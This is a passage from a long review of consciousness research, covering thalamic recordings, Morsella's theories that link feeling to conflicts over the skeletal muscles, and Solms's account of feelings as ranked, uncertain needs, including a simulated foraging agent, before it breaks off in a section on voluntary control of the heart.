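Human studies of conscious perception have concentrated on the cortex, partly because researchers can rarely record from deeper regions. In 2025 a team in China reported recordings from five patients who had electrodes in the thalamus as part of an experimental treatment for headaches. The patients looked for a striped pattern so faint that they saw it only sometimes. When they saw it, activity changed earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus than in the prefrontal cortex.

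*Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the study, calls these nuclei the "gatekeepers" of conscious perception. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review, the patients could not prepare their answers during a delay after the pattern, so the activity was probably not just preparation for a response. But the recordings do not show that the thalamus caused the patients to consciously perceive the pattern. To test this, researchers would have to change thalamic activity and see whether people's perception changed.

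Earlier recordings are consistent with this. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) describes an electrical signal in the thalamus that accompanied seeing a faint face. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* (2022) found that thalamic activity in six patients predicted, before a picture appeared, whether they would detect it. The thalamus may therefore help prepare the cortex for a signal as well as respond to it.

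The finding extends beyond vision. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* (2025) describes recordings from individual neurons during brain surgery, made while awake patients reported whether they had felt a faint touch on the palm. Some neurons in the thalamus responded differently to touches the patients felt than to touches they missed. The patients answered aloud after a delay, so the activity was unlikely to reflect a hand movement.

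These results do not favour any one of the four theories, because several already include connections between the thalamus and cortex. They do suggest looking in the thalamus for differences between felt and unfelt bodily signals, since spinal signals from the organs also pass through it. For example, recordings made as the bladder fills could show whether the same nuclei respond differently when people begin to feel it.

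### Mostly neutral pictures

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined 45 experiments that addressed theories of consciousness. Thirty-two used neutral visual material, and only one concerned a sensation from inside the body. None used pleasant or unpleasant material, although under looser criteria 6 of 57 did. They chose the studies to represent influential theories rather than to cover all research, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

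The theories often neglect the body too. In *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021) reviewed articles on 29 theories and scored how thoroughly they discussed sensory and autonomic information. Only six received the highest score. Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that the theories in their debate centre on the cortex, while others, such as those of Merker and Solms, give a larger role to structures beneath it.

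Neutral pictures are easier to study because researchers can show them for an exact time and hide them with a mask. In vision and hearing, they can also estimate without asking the person, from brain activity, whether he or she has noticed something. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige report that nobody has yet validated such a measure for interoception.

A theory that works for neutral pictures may not work for hunger or pain. People can see a face without finding it pleasant or unpleasant, but pain normally feels bad and makes them want it to stop. A better test would keep a bodily signal constant while the feeling changed, much as the face mask changed people's air hunger without changing their carbon dioxide levels.

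## The hypothesis that consciousness serves conflicts over the skeletal muscles

Morsella's supramodular interaction theory, published in 2005, tries to explain why people feel hunger but not blood pressure. It holds that people are conscious of a process if it could compete with other processes for control of the skeletal muscles. Hunger can make a person want to approach food while fear makes them want to move away from it, and their legs cannot do both at once. The reflex that corrects blood pressure acts on the heart and blood vessels, so it does not compete for control of the skeletal muscles.

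### Explanations that fail

Morsella arrived at skeletal muscle by ruling out other differences between conscious and automatic processes. He had already used the pupil reflex to eliminate complexity and control, and saying that felt processes are under *conscious* control would be circular.

Many theorists think that consciousness combines information that would otherwise stay separate. Morsella tested this idea against illusions. In the McGurk effect, a person watches someone mouth "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba", and hears "da". The brain has combined conflicting sight and sound without the person noticing the conflict or its resolution. Memory and prediction don't explain consciousness any better. The brain uses both unconsciously when it judges depth, and pulling out a thorn hurts although it requires hardly any memory.

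Muscle type separated the cases better. Inhaling, coughing, blinking, scratching, swallowing and urinating all involve skeletal muscle. Smooth muscle changes the width of the pupils, blood vessels and airways, and moves food through the gut. The heart has its own type of muscle.

### The hot plate, the ice and the pupil

The person with the scorching plate wants both to drop it and to save the dinner. Someone trapped under ice has to hold their breath but still feels the urge to inhale. Knowing that inhaling would drown them does not weaken the urge, just as hot sand does not hurt less when there is water on the other side.

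Morsella inferred that separate brain systems produce these urges, and that none of them can use the others' information. He listed nine basic systems, which deal with air, water, food, tissue damage, temperature, sleep and three kinds of elimination. Another system, which he called instrumental, plans movements such as walking or lifting, whatever the motive.

Each system can move the body without consciousness, as when a hand jerks away from a stove, but in Morsella's theory the systems need consciousness to influence a single action together. A person can therefore drop a hot plate unconsciously but needs consciousness to keep holding it. *The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness* calls holding on an "integrated action", in which two plans, each able to produce behaviour alone, act on the same skeletal muscle at once. The person feels both urges but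 not how the brain resolves the conflict. In the McGurk effect, by contrast, the person is aware of the outcome but not of the conflict.

According to PRISM, the principle of "parallel responses into skeletal muscle", a process is conscious if its tendencies "could ever conflict" with plans for the skeletal muscles. By this rule, the pupil reflex is unconscious because our ancestors never had to control their pupils to get food or avoid pain. Peristalsis is also unconscious, since it can continue whatever the limbs and jaw are doing. Chewing is conscious because it can conflict with talking or with spitting out something foul. Emptying the bladder is conscious too, because holding urine in depends on the outer sphincter and reaching a toilet depends on the legs.

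A conflict can exist without the muscles moving, so the theory is consistent with the volunteers having felt air hunger while completely paralysed. Their brains could still have produced rival plans.

### Intending to move left and right at once

*The Essence of Conscious Conflict* (2009) describes experiments in which people kept still while intending to move both left and right. This changed their experience more than holding compatible intentions did. The effect was equally strong for arm and finger movements, but the researchers found none when the conflict involved smooth muscle. Since nobody moved in either condition, the difference cannot have come from carrying out a movement.

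The conditions in the smooth-muscle comparison differed both in the type of muscle and in whether people could hold two opposing intentions, because people can intend to move a finger but cannot directly intend to narrow a blood vessel or a pupil. Either difference might explain the result.

The experiments also do not fully match the original theory. The instrumental system handles both moving a finger left and moving it right, and Morsella allows that conflicts within one system can be settled unconsciously. The experiments support the broad idea that people feel clashing movement plans, but they do not test whether hunger and pain need consciousness to influence an action together.

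In 2013, researchers repeated the finger experiment with 14 people in a brain scanner. The participants first trained on the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in blue, and learned to notice their urge to make an error. They then rated their experience in the same way while intending to move a finger left, right or both. Incompatible intentions again produced higher ratings.

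The researchers looked for matching activity in regions linked to urges and self-control, including the parietal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the side of the prefrontal cortex. The ratings consistently correlated with activity in the left postcentral gyrus, a strip of parietal cortex that receives touch and position signals from the right side of the body. This suggests that people may simply have been rating the tension in their finger, since a finger held ready to move in both directions may be tenser than one held ready to move in one.

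Fourteen is also a small sample. The formula from the fear-learning studies shows how large an effect has to be before such a study can detect it:

d = 2.16 / √14 ≈ 0.58

When a study compares conditions within the same 14 people, t must reach 2.16 for the difference to be statistically significant. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its true size were about 0.8, which psychologists consider large.

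### What do ratings of conflict measure?

Ratings of an "urge to err" might not reflect a felt clash between responses. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* points out that in the Stroop task people can see that the word doesn't match the ink color. They could give a high rating on the eight-point scale for that reason alone.

Morsella and his colleagues had tried to rule this out with a task in which people saw a row of letters and pressed a left key if the middle letter was S or M and a right key if it was P or H. The outer letters look different from the middle one in both SSMSS and SSPSS, but they call for a different key only in SSPSS. People reported a stronger urge to err for SSPSS, so the visible mismatch did not fully explain their reports. But they had learned which letters went with which key, and could still have worked out which trials ought to feel harder.

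People may also judge the urge to err partly from how long they took to answer. *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance* describes an experiment in which ratings of this urge rose with reaction time, and rose more steeply when electrodes had detected muscle activity in the wrong hand. The ratings therefore seem to reflect some information about rival movements as well as a judgement of speed.

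### Posture, palpitations and the colour yellow

Several familiar experiences do not fit the division between skeletal and other muscle.

| Experience or process | Muscle involved | Usually felt? | What a defender of PRISM could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's balance | Skeletal | Mostly not | No other plan is competing |
| Routine breathing | Skeletal | Mostly not | No other plan is competing |
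| Palpitations | Heart muscle | Yes | The person feels the chest wall, and might stop running |
| Nausea | Smooth and skeletal | Yes | Vomiting uses the diaphragm and abdominal muscles |
| Gut cramp | Smooth | Yes | The pain makes the person curl up or stop eating |
| Seeing yellow | None directly | Yes | Colour can guide the hand towards ripe fruit |

The replies about posture and breathing look reasonable, and Morsella explicitly says that skeletal muscle often works unconsciously. But these replies conflict with another part of his theory. People feel hungry even when nothing competes with eating, which he explains by "chronic engagement", the idea that the systems contribute to consciousness all the time, whether or not there is a conflict. He compares this to traffic lights, which keep running when nobody needs them. This wastes effort but requires no extra mechanism to turn the systems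 on when they are needed.

If that is right, the system for air should also contribute all the time, and people should always feel themselves breathing. Perhaps they do, faintly, without noticing. People's reports cannot settle whether they do, as with the filmgoer's full bladder. If they don't always feel it, chronic engagement applies to hunger but not to breathing, and the theory needs to explain the difference.

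Nausea fits the hypothesis well, since it stops people eating and often comes before vomiting. Gut cramps are harder to explain, because strong contractions hurt and ordinary ones go unnoticed, although the same smooth muscle produces both. A defender can attribute the pain to the tissue-damage system, but then the type of muscle carrying out a process no longer predicts whether people feel it. That depends instead on whether the process sets off a second one that calls for action by the skeletal muscles.

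Morsella explains colour perception by its use to our ancestors. Seeing yellow helped them choose fruit, though it may be useless to someone gazing at the sun. He treats films similarly, because they activate systems that cannot distinguish danger on the screen from real danger. He leaves music, humour and nostalgia outside the theory for now.

### Is "could ever" too generous?

These replies all rely on the word "could". A feeling that affects no movement now might have affected one in other circumstances, and it is hard to think of an exception.

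The problem is worse because researchers learn about feelings from people's reports. People report a feeling by speaking or pressing a button, and both use skeletal muscle, so anything a person can report can influence the skeletal muscles. Part of the match between felt processes and skeletal action therefore comes from the method, and would appear even if PRISM were wrong.

Morsella limits what "could ever" allows. He imagines a laboratory in which people earn food by suppressing their pupil reflex, so that the reflex conflicts with hunger. He expects they still would not feel their pupils widen or narrow, because evolution fixed which systems contribute to consciousness. This is a definite prediction, but it makes testing the hypothesis depend on which conflicts occurred in the past, which nobody can observe.

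Low blood pressure is a problem for the hypothesis. Someone about to faint would benefit from lying down, which uses the skeletal muscles and could conflict with running from a predator. Low blood pressure should therefore produce an urge as distinct as thirst, but it produces at most a vague faintness. A defender could answer that the brain has no built-in tendency to move in response to low pressure, but that would be circular if the only evidence were that people don't feel one. Researchers could avoid this circularity by identifying such tendencies from behaviour. For example, mice deprived of water will work to get it, so an experimenter could slightly lower the blood pressure of mice and see whether they work to restore it.

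Morsella wrote that the theory would be false if people could unconsciously suppress any of the more than 20 tendencies on his list, such as coughing, scratching or pulling away from pain. The theory also predicts that a subliminal word such as "endure" would not help anyone keep a hand in cold water for longer, and that no one could learn unconsciously to press a lever for food. Finding no effect of subliminal words would only weakly support the theory, because several reported effects of such words on complex behaviour have failed to replicate.

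### Passive frame theory

The theory changed in 2016 with *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, in which Morsella, Godwin and colleagues imagine a simple mammal resting in a warm cave. It can see the opening but does not respond to it for hours. Then it smells smoke and goes out through the opening, hesitantly because the cave is warm. The opening looks the same as before, but the smell has changed how the animal responds to it.

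In passive frame theory, the conscious field is everything an animal is conscious of at one moment. Unconscious processes produce each item in the field, and other unconscious processes choose an action in response to all the items together. The theory gets its name because the field acts as a frame that limits how the animal responds to any one item.

Conflict matters less here than it did in 2005. A sight or smell can shape an action just by being part of the scene, which makes it easier to explain why people see things they have no urge to act on. Consciousness also has a smaller role. In *Passive frame theory*, their reply to critics, Morsella, Godwin and colleagues hold that items in the conscious field cannot influence one another, so one conscious thought never leads directly to the next. They also hold that the same field would always produce the same voluntary action.

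The new version also differs from global workspace theory, because Morsella and colleagues think conscious information reaches only the systems that control skeletal muscle. If so, a person's memory of a face they saw yesterday would have to come from the unconscious processes that produced the sight of the face, not from the conscious sight itself.

These bold claims are hard to test because nobody has exactly the same conscious field twice, so we can't check whether the same field would lead to the same action. The theory also takes the contents of the field as given. It explains what the smell of smoke does once the animal is conscious of it, but offers less explanation of why low blood pressure never enters the field.

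### Choosing without awareness

The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei beneath the cortex, help the brain choose between actions. They hold back most of the movements the cortex could start and release the selected one. People are not aware of this process. If a circuit can resolve conflicts over the muscles without awareness, it is unclear why they should require consciousness.

Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella (2012), in *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”*, accept part of this objection. They cite experiments in which people pressed the correct one of two buttons in response to a cue they had not consciously seen. They argue that the brain can link a cue to an action unconsciously, and needs consciousness only when two such links compete to control the muscles. They also report that consciousness does not seem to require the basal ganglia, so choosing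 an action and feeling a conflict may happen in different parts of the brain.

Passive frame theory fits this more easily because, in that theory, consciousness presents the options but the choice itself is unconscious. But the same objection applies to presenting the options. The basal ganglia receive signals about reward and threat as well as movement, and might be able to weigh hunger against pain without anyone feeling either. Morsella grants that a nervous system could in principle combine such tendencies without feeling, but claims that ours happened to evolve a way that involves it.

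Swallowing is a harder case for Morsella. Food and air share the throat, so circuits in the brainstem briefly stop breathing during each swallow, even in sleep. Inhaling and swallowing are both on his list of tendencies and belong to different systems, yet the brain resolves the conflict between them without consciousness. He could reply that a swallow is over in about a second, before any urge to breathe has built up. This would save the theory by limiting it to conflicts that last.

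People in laboratory experiments can also fail to feel a conflict between rival movements. In *Feeling the Conflict* (2014), Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche used masked priming, in which a hidden cue prepares a person to give either the right or the wrong response to a visible target. People usually adjust how they respond after a trial with a conflict, but the researchers found this adjustment only when people had felt a conflict. When the feeling did not match the actual conflict, errors on the next trial depended on the feeling.

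This result supports Morsella's hypothesis in one way, since it suggests that feeling a conflict affects later behaviour. But it also means that two movement plans can clash without the person feeling it. Abrahamse and Braem (2015), in *Experience a conflict—either consciously or not*, questioned whether people need to experience a conflict consciously to adapt to it. The link between the feeling and later behaviour is also only a correlation, and a strong conflict might separately cause both the feeling and the adjustment.

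The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik commented on passive frame theory in 2016. Judging from the reply by Morsella and colleagues, she questioned how much the theory explains, given how sophisticated unconscious processing can be, and asked about consciousness in perception. Morsella and colleagues answered that the brain settles perceptual conflicts, such as binocular rivalry, before anything becomes conscious, and that people feel only conflicts about what to do.

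That may be true of conflicts, but researchers still disagree about what consciousness combines. Mudrik and others suggested in 2014 that it combines meanings, which Morsella and colleagues say is at odds with their own proposal. The experiment with briefly flashed pairs of objects slightly favours Mudrik's view, because awareness mattered even though the relation between the objects did not create a conflict between two movements.

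### A conflict confined to the organs

The support for the theory is mainly taxonomic and behavioural, as a 2026 review notes. The taxonomic evidence comes from sorting known processes by the muscles they involve, and the behavioural evidence comes from ratings and reaction times. More examples of skeletal conflicts would not help much, because rival theories also predict that people feel them. Holding one's breath under ice, for example, creates a conflict over the diaphragm, but it is also uncertain, important and urgent.

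A conflict that involved only autonomic organs would distinguish between these explanations. PRISM predicts that people would never feel such a conflict, however severe it was. If feeling instead depends on how uncertain or important a need is, as Solms and colleagues suggest with their example of a burning building, people might feel a serious enough conflict between organs even if no skeletal action could help.

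Mild conflicts of this kind are common. When someone reads a label in a dark cupboard, the darkness tends to widen their pupils while focusing close up tends to narrow them, but they don't feel the conflict. This agrees with PRISM, but so little depends on the outcome that other theories would predict the same. The conflict is more serious when a swimmer falls into icy water. Cold on the face slows the heart while shock and exertion speed it up. The swimmer feels a great deal, but the cold skin and the struggle to breathe make it impossible to tell whether the conflict in the heart adds to what they feel.

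A proper test would send the same organ opposing commands in one condition and matching commands in another, while keeping touch, pain, breathing and the organ's actual movement the same. If people could reliably tell the two conditions apart by feel, PRISM would be false. If they could not, the result would support PRISM only if recordings showed that the organ had received both commands and that signals about the conflict had reached the cortex. The unfelt rectal balloon shows that signals from an organ can reach the cortex without being felt. Without such recordings, people might feel nothing because the signals never reached the brain, not because of the type of muscle.

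## The hypothesis that feelings rank competing needs

An animal cannot drink, hunt and sleep at the same time, and several researchers think that feelings help it choose. In their view, people feel a need when meeting it calls for flexible action, such as finding a stream, and feel nothing when a fixed response is enough. On this hypothesis, consciousness depends on how urgent a need is or how unclear it is what to do about it, whereas on Morsella's it depends on which muscles a process might compete for.

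### Denton, Cabanac and Damasio

The physiologist Derek Denton called states such as hunger, thirst and air hunger "primordial emotions". *On the Hierarchical Organization of Oscillatory Assemblies* describes them as instinctive sensations that drive an animal to satisfy a bodily need, and includes fatigue, the mating drive and the drive to avoid pain. Denton stressed that they "commandeer the whole stream of consciousness", a phrase Newen and Montemayor (2025) take up in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. This is true of choking but less true of mild thirst, which begins at about the same blood concentration as the kidneys' response and is easy to ignore.

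Michel Cabanac, whose volunteers found cool water pleasant only when they were too hot, was more interested in how people compare needs. In 1992 he proposed that pleasure is a "common currency". Cold and tiredness are physically very different, but both are unpleasant to some degree, so a person can add up the pleasure and displeasure of each option and choose the best total. In a 1983 experiment, he and a colleague had lightly dressed people walk on a treadmill in a cool chamber. The researchers fixed either the slope or the temperature, and the walkers adjusted the other. The walkers tended to choose combinations that minimized the total displeasure in their ratings of cold and effort.

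In 1986, before the phrase "common currency" referred to feeling, the ecologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston used it for an animal's expected success in surviving and reproducing. Animals could have evolved to compare options on that scale whether or not they felt anything.

Antonio Damasio gives feelings a wider role. His *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* distinguishes emotional feelings, such as anger, from older, homeostatic feelings, which reflect the state of the body. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* holds that homeostatic feelings show an organism whether it is doing well or badly and suggest what it should do next, such as look for food or safety. Singer and Damasio give infection as an example. The worse the infection, the worse the person feels, and the feeling lasts until the infection clears, which encourages them to protect themselves.

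Singer and Damasio also say that homeostatic feelings arise when the body departs significantly from balance, for the worse (as in hunger) or for the better (as in well-being). But high blood pressure is also a significant departure, and people don't feel it. Damasio therefore needs another condition to specify which departures people feel.

### Solms's felt uncertainty

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, proposes that the further condition is uncertainty. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, argues that people experience rising uncertainty about meeting a need as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* quotes his short version, that consciousness is "felt uncertainty". Solms and colleagues describe a process that goes roughly like this:

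1. The body has to keep each of several quantities within a range. A departure from the range creates a need.
2. In familiar conditions, an inborn response such as sweating meets the need without any feeling.
3. In unfamiliar conditions the inborn response may fail, and the animal becomes uncertain how to meet the need.
4. The brain compares its needs with one another and with the opportunities at hand, and gives one of them priority.
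5. The animal feels that need. It tries something, and the feeling eases or worsens as the animal becomes more or less confident that the action is working.
6. It keeps or changes the action accordingly and learns from the result. Meanwhile fixed responses look after the other needs, any of which may take priority later.

If feeling depends on how confident the animal is that it will recover, that would explain why drinking relieves thirst so early. It would not explain why nobody feels the drop in vasopressin, which happens just as early.

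Other familiar feelings involve little uncertainty. Someone standing in front of a full fridge knows how to stop being hungry but still feels hungry, and people feel chilly even with a blanket within reach. Solms and colleagues describe the needs people feel in two ways, as needs they are uncertain about meeting and as needs that demand voluntary action. These usually go together, but eating from a full fridge takes voluntary action and involves little uncertainty, so voluntary action predicts the hunger better. If a defender of the theory relies on voluntary action instead, uncertainty explains less about which needs people feel.

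People can also feel several needs at once, such as sleepiness and hunger. Solms and colleagues allow more than one need to be salient at a time, which is reasonable but makes it harder to predict what a person will feel.

Solms and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't involve bodily needs. In experiments in the 1950s, researchers kept an image perfectly still on the retina, and it soon faded from view. Solms and colleagues take this to show that people stop being conscious of what they can predict completely. A simpler explanation is that neurons in the visual system respond less and less to an unchanging input. People can also remain conscious of a steady toothache or a constant ringing in the ears for months, even though both are very predictable.

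A more direct test would keep a need constant and change only how uncertain people are of relief. Two groups of volunteers could breathe the same amount of carbon dioxide, with one group watching a countdown to fresh air and the other not knowing when it would come. If Solms is right, the second group should feel more air hunger. The researchers would have to measure anxiety separately, because it might produce the same result.

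Solms locates the ranking of needs in the midbrain. Closer To Truth's *Solms’s Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness* describes a "midbrain decision triangle" that includes the periaqueductal grey, which also helps control the bladder and defensive freezing. The main evidence for giving the brainstem this role is that very small injuries in or near its parabrachial nuclei can cause coma, whereas people can lose large areas of cortex and stay conscious. This shows that people need the brainstem to be conscious, but not that it produces feelings, since it might only enable other regions to produce them.

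### Expected free energy

Solms states his theory in the terms of active inference, a mathematical framework in which an agent (an animal or a program) chooses actions by predicting what it will sense. The agent gives each possible plan a score called its expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores. The name comes from an analogy with physics and has nothing to do with calories. In the version that Solms's group uses, the score has two parts:

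G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the mismatch between the results the agent predicts from a plan and the results it prefers. Ambiguity is how unclear the signals it receives are likely to be if it follows the plan. A route through thick fog has high ambiguity even if it leads to water.

The framework writes a preference as a probability, with preferred results treated as more probable. Risk is then a sum over the possible results:

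risk = sum of q × ln(q / p)

Here q is the probability of a result under the plan, and p is the probability that represents the agent's preference for that result. Suppose a thirsty animal's preference is 0.9 for getting enough water and 0.1 for not getting enough. Walking to a spring it knows has an 80% chance of providing enough water, so the risk is 0.04. Searching at random has a 50% chance, so the risk is 0.51. If the two plans are equally ambiguous, walking to the spring has the lower score.

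Solms claims that an animal's changing confidence in its plans, as the animal itself experiences it, is its pleasure or displeasure, though the calculation includes no term for feeling.

### Overheating and suffocating at once

Solms and colleagues use the animal in the burning building to argue that the brain must keep its needs separate. The animal might be at 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation, where 10 is fatal. If its brain added these into a "total need" of 16 out of 20, the animal could lower the total by dealing with the heat alone, and then suffocate.

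The table gives invented numbers for the example. The last column shows total displeasure instead of total need, where a need at level n counts as n / (10 − n) of displeasure.

| Action | Overheating | Suffocation | Total need | Total displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Move to a cool corner full of smoke | 1 | 10 | 11 | Infinite |
| Run past the flames to a window | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4.7 |

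An animal that minimised total need would choose the smoky corner and die, whereas one that minimised total displeasure would run for the window. In this example, displeasure rises steeply as a need approaches the fatal level, so being cool can't make up for having no air.

Adding values for different needs is therefore dangerous only when the scale lets a gain in one cancel a fatal loss in another. Cabanac proposed adding pleasure and displeasure, not the needs themselves, so the suffocation example does not refute him as long as the displeasure of suffocating grows fast enough to outweigh any pleasure from meeting other needs.

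Solms and colleagues also need a single scale, because the animal can only go one way. They acknowledge in a note that expected free energy is the single criterion, but explain that the brain calculates it from a model in which the needs remain distinct. One of the group's programs adds up the different needs' contributions to a plan's score. A plan that is likely to end in a strongly unwanted state gets a very bad score, much like the smoky corner in the last column. The practical difference from Cabanac is smaller than it first looks. Cabanac holds that people compare options by how pleasant they are, so the feeling itself is the common scale. Solms thinks the brain compares plans by a calculated score, and that feeling is what it is like to be the system whose confidence in those plans is changing.

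### An artificial forager with three needs

Solms and his colleagues have built simple artificial agents to study how ranking needs affects survival. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes one that moves around a grid of 36 squares, with food on one square and water on another. Its hunger and thirst worsen with every step. Drinking relieves thirst but puts the agent under water, where it loses oxygen twice as fast as it regains it on land. The agent "dies" if any of the three needs reaches its limit. It has to estimate its needs because the signals it receives about them are unreliable. It plans three steps ahead.

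The researchers compared four versions. In the basic version, every signal was correct 65% of the time. In the second, the signal for whichever need the agent judged closest to its limit was correct 90% of the time, and the other two were correct 52.5% of the time. The third kept the signals equally reliable but made food or water more attractive the more the agent seemed to lack it. The fourth combined both changes.

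| Version | Average survival, out of 120 steps |
|---|---|
| Basic | 67 |
| Clearer signal for the most urgent need | 100 |
| Stronger preference for what is lacking | 80 |
| Both | 113 |

The improvement from 67 to 80 steps could have been due to chance. But on 72 new maps, each change helped on average, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

In an earlier version, *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) found that the agent survived to the end of 41% of runs if it got a clearer signal about its most urgent need, and 20% if it treated all its needs alike. Favouring the least urgent need was worse than favouring none. On easy maps where hunger was nearly always the main problem, an agent that always favoured hunger did as well as one that ranked its needs afresh at each step,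 but ranking was better by about 23 percentage points when hunger and thirst took turns as the main problem. This supports the practical half of the theory, that ranking needs is useful when they compete.

The results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis's claim about uncertainty. Both agents prioritized the need with the largest estimated shortfall rather than the need they were least sure how to meet. In the earlier experiments, the researchers had also switched off the part of the score that rewards gaining information. The results therefore show the benefits of ranking by urgency, which Denton or Cabanac could accept just as easily.

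The agent's survival also doesn't show that it feels anything. The researchers wrote the rule that ranks the needs, and it only has to find the largest of three numbers. Grimbly and colleagues point out that clearer signals and stronger preferences can lead to the same survival, so even a perfect match with an animal's behaviour would not show which mechanism the animal uses, let alone whether that mechanism comes with a feeling.

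Solms and colleagues considered testing a related agent with a method from animal research. Zebrafish learn to spend time where they have received cocaine, which meets no bodily need, and many scientists conclude that the fish like how it feels. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, specialists in animal and artificial consciousness chose this kind of test as the most convincing single sign of consciousness. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass by returning to a place where its signals had once meant relief, even after the relief had stopped. They have not reported running the test, and they concede that passing it would not be enough to show that the agent is conscious, because an unfeeling device with a faulty sensor could also mistake cocaine for food.

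They conclude that researchers should look at the mechanism. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reach a similar view with a statistical model that gives more weight to evidence about a system's detailed organisation than to its outward behaviour. But their model also shows how much the verdict depends on which level of organisation a person thinks matters. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, considers consciousness more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On that view, improving a foraging program would not bring anyone closer to building one that feels. Damasio said in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) that a robot might develop some kind of consciousness, though not like ours, because it does not grow, age and die as a living body does. The forager does not die in that way either, since running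 out of oxygen only means that a number reaches its limit and the run ends.

### Why would the result be felt?

If a program can rank needs and track uncertainty, it is unclear why a brain has to feel the result. In 2019 Solms answered that philosophers had been asking about the wrong functions, such as sight and memory. People can perceive and remember things unconsciously, so explaining those functions doesn't explain experience. But he thought an unconscious feeling, one that nobody feels, made no sense, and he concluded that an explanation of feeling would also explain experience.

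Feelings are conscious by definition, but this does not show that a brain must have them to rank its needs. The basal ganglia already help to choose between actions without the person being aware of it.

Singer and Damasio argue that feelings could not guide an animal's responses if the animal did not know about them. But the kidneys also respond to a shortage of water, and nobody feels them do it. Finding a stream requires more, because information about the shortage has to reach memory and planning. This is a reason for conscious access, but it leaves open whether access has to come with feeling, the question their argument was supposed to answer.

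Newen and Montemayor, who think that the most basic feelings work as an alarm, face the same difficulty and partly accept it. They grant that an animal can react to a threat without consciousness, as when a hand leaves a hot stove before the pain arrives. But they argue that the pain is still useful afterwards, because it keeps the person from touching the stove again, makes them protect the hand while it heals and lets them learn from a single burn. These are good reasons to have a lasting signal that many parts of the brain can use, but they are reasons for the signal to be felt only if an unfelt one could not have the same effects.

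Solms and colleagues' main reply is that valence is inherently subjective. A lack of oxygen is bad for the animal in the burning building but not for the universe, so the badness exists only from the animal's point of view. They argue that a brain that registers the lack of oxygen as bad must therefore register it subjectively, and that there must be something it is like to be in that state.

This argument relies on two meanings of "subjective". A state can be subjective because it is good or bad for a particular individual, or because there is something it is like to be in it. The first doesn't guarantee the second. Drought is bad for a tomato plant, but few people think that the plant feels thirsty. Damasio holds that bacteria regulate themselves without feeling anything, and *Phenomenal consciousness* proposes that simple ancestors of animals responded differently to good and bad events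 long before there was any sensation.

Solms and colleagues accept that they begin with a limited sense of the word, and add a further condition. Their agent has no direct access to its body. It receives signals across a boundary, which they call a Markov blanket, and has to infer what is happening on the other side. It can therefore be wrong about its own needs, and its estimates belong to it alone. But a thermostat next to a hot lamp also misreads the temperature of the room, and only its own sensor is affected. The agent is more sophisticated, since it compares several needs and adjusts its confidence, but the argument lacks a reason why this extra processing should be felt.

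They argue similarly about the qualities of different feelings. Because 8 out of 10 for overheating is not the same as 8 out of 10 for suffocation, the brain has to treat the two needs as different categories, like weight and height. They suggest that this might be why feelings evolved to feel different from one another. But categories can be kept separate without feeling different, as weight and height are on a medical form.

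They also compare feelings with colours. Swapping one person's experience of red with another's experience of green might not change how either behaves, but someone who enjoyed injury and hated food would soon die. They concede in a note that this argument limits only what a feeling could be like if it is conscious.

Solms is perhaps best read as identifying feelings with uncertainty, much as physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. Physicists accepted that identity because molecular motion explained so much of what heat does, not because they could deduce it from the word "heat". Solms's proposal could earn support in the same way if feelings closely followed uncertainty across many needs and conditions. At present, hunger counts against it, because people still feel hungry in front of a full fridge, when there is little uncertainty about getting food.

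Solms thinks brain activity and experience are two appearances of one underlying process. He writes that asking how the body produces experience is like asking how lightning causes thunder. The comparison does not support this view well, because lightning does cause thunder, by heating the air so fast that its expansion makes a loud sound.

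## Deliberate control of the heart, gut, pupils and breath

People can raise an arm by deciding to. They cannot speed up their heart that way, but many can do it by imagining that a car is skidding towards them. Morsella and Solms both connect feeling with voluntary action, so the extent of voluntary control over the organs matters for their hypotheses.

With a direct command, intending a change is enough to produce it, as in raising an arm. Indirect influence means doing or imagining something else that changes the organ, such as running or picturing danger. Learned control comes from practising with a reward or with a display of the organ's activity. This practice might teach a direct command, or it might only teach a more effective way to influence the organ indirectly.

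### From the cortex to the heart

When someone pictures the skidding car, the cortex and amygdala signal to the hypothalamus, which signals to two groups of brainstem neurons that change the heart rate. Neurons in the nucleus ambiguus slow the heart through the vagus nerve, and when they become less active, the heart speeds up within a beat or two. Neurons in the rostral ventrolateral medulla speed up the heart over several seconds through the spinal cord and sympathetic nerves. Sympathetic nerves also make the adrenal medulla, the core of a gland on top of each kidney, release adrenaline into the blood.

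Imagining danger works because thoughts of danger are already linked to this route. The psychologist Neal Miller demonstrated such a link in his 1935 doctoral thesis, which Coons describes in *Miller, Neal Elgar*. Volunteers learned that the letter T came before an electric shock and the number 4 did not. Afterwards, both the letter and the mere thought of it changed the electrical conductance of their skin. For most people, the words "beat faster" have no such link, unless they call up an exciting thought or make the person tense their muscles.

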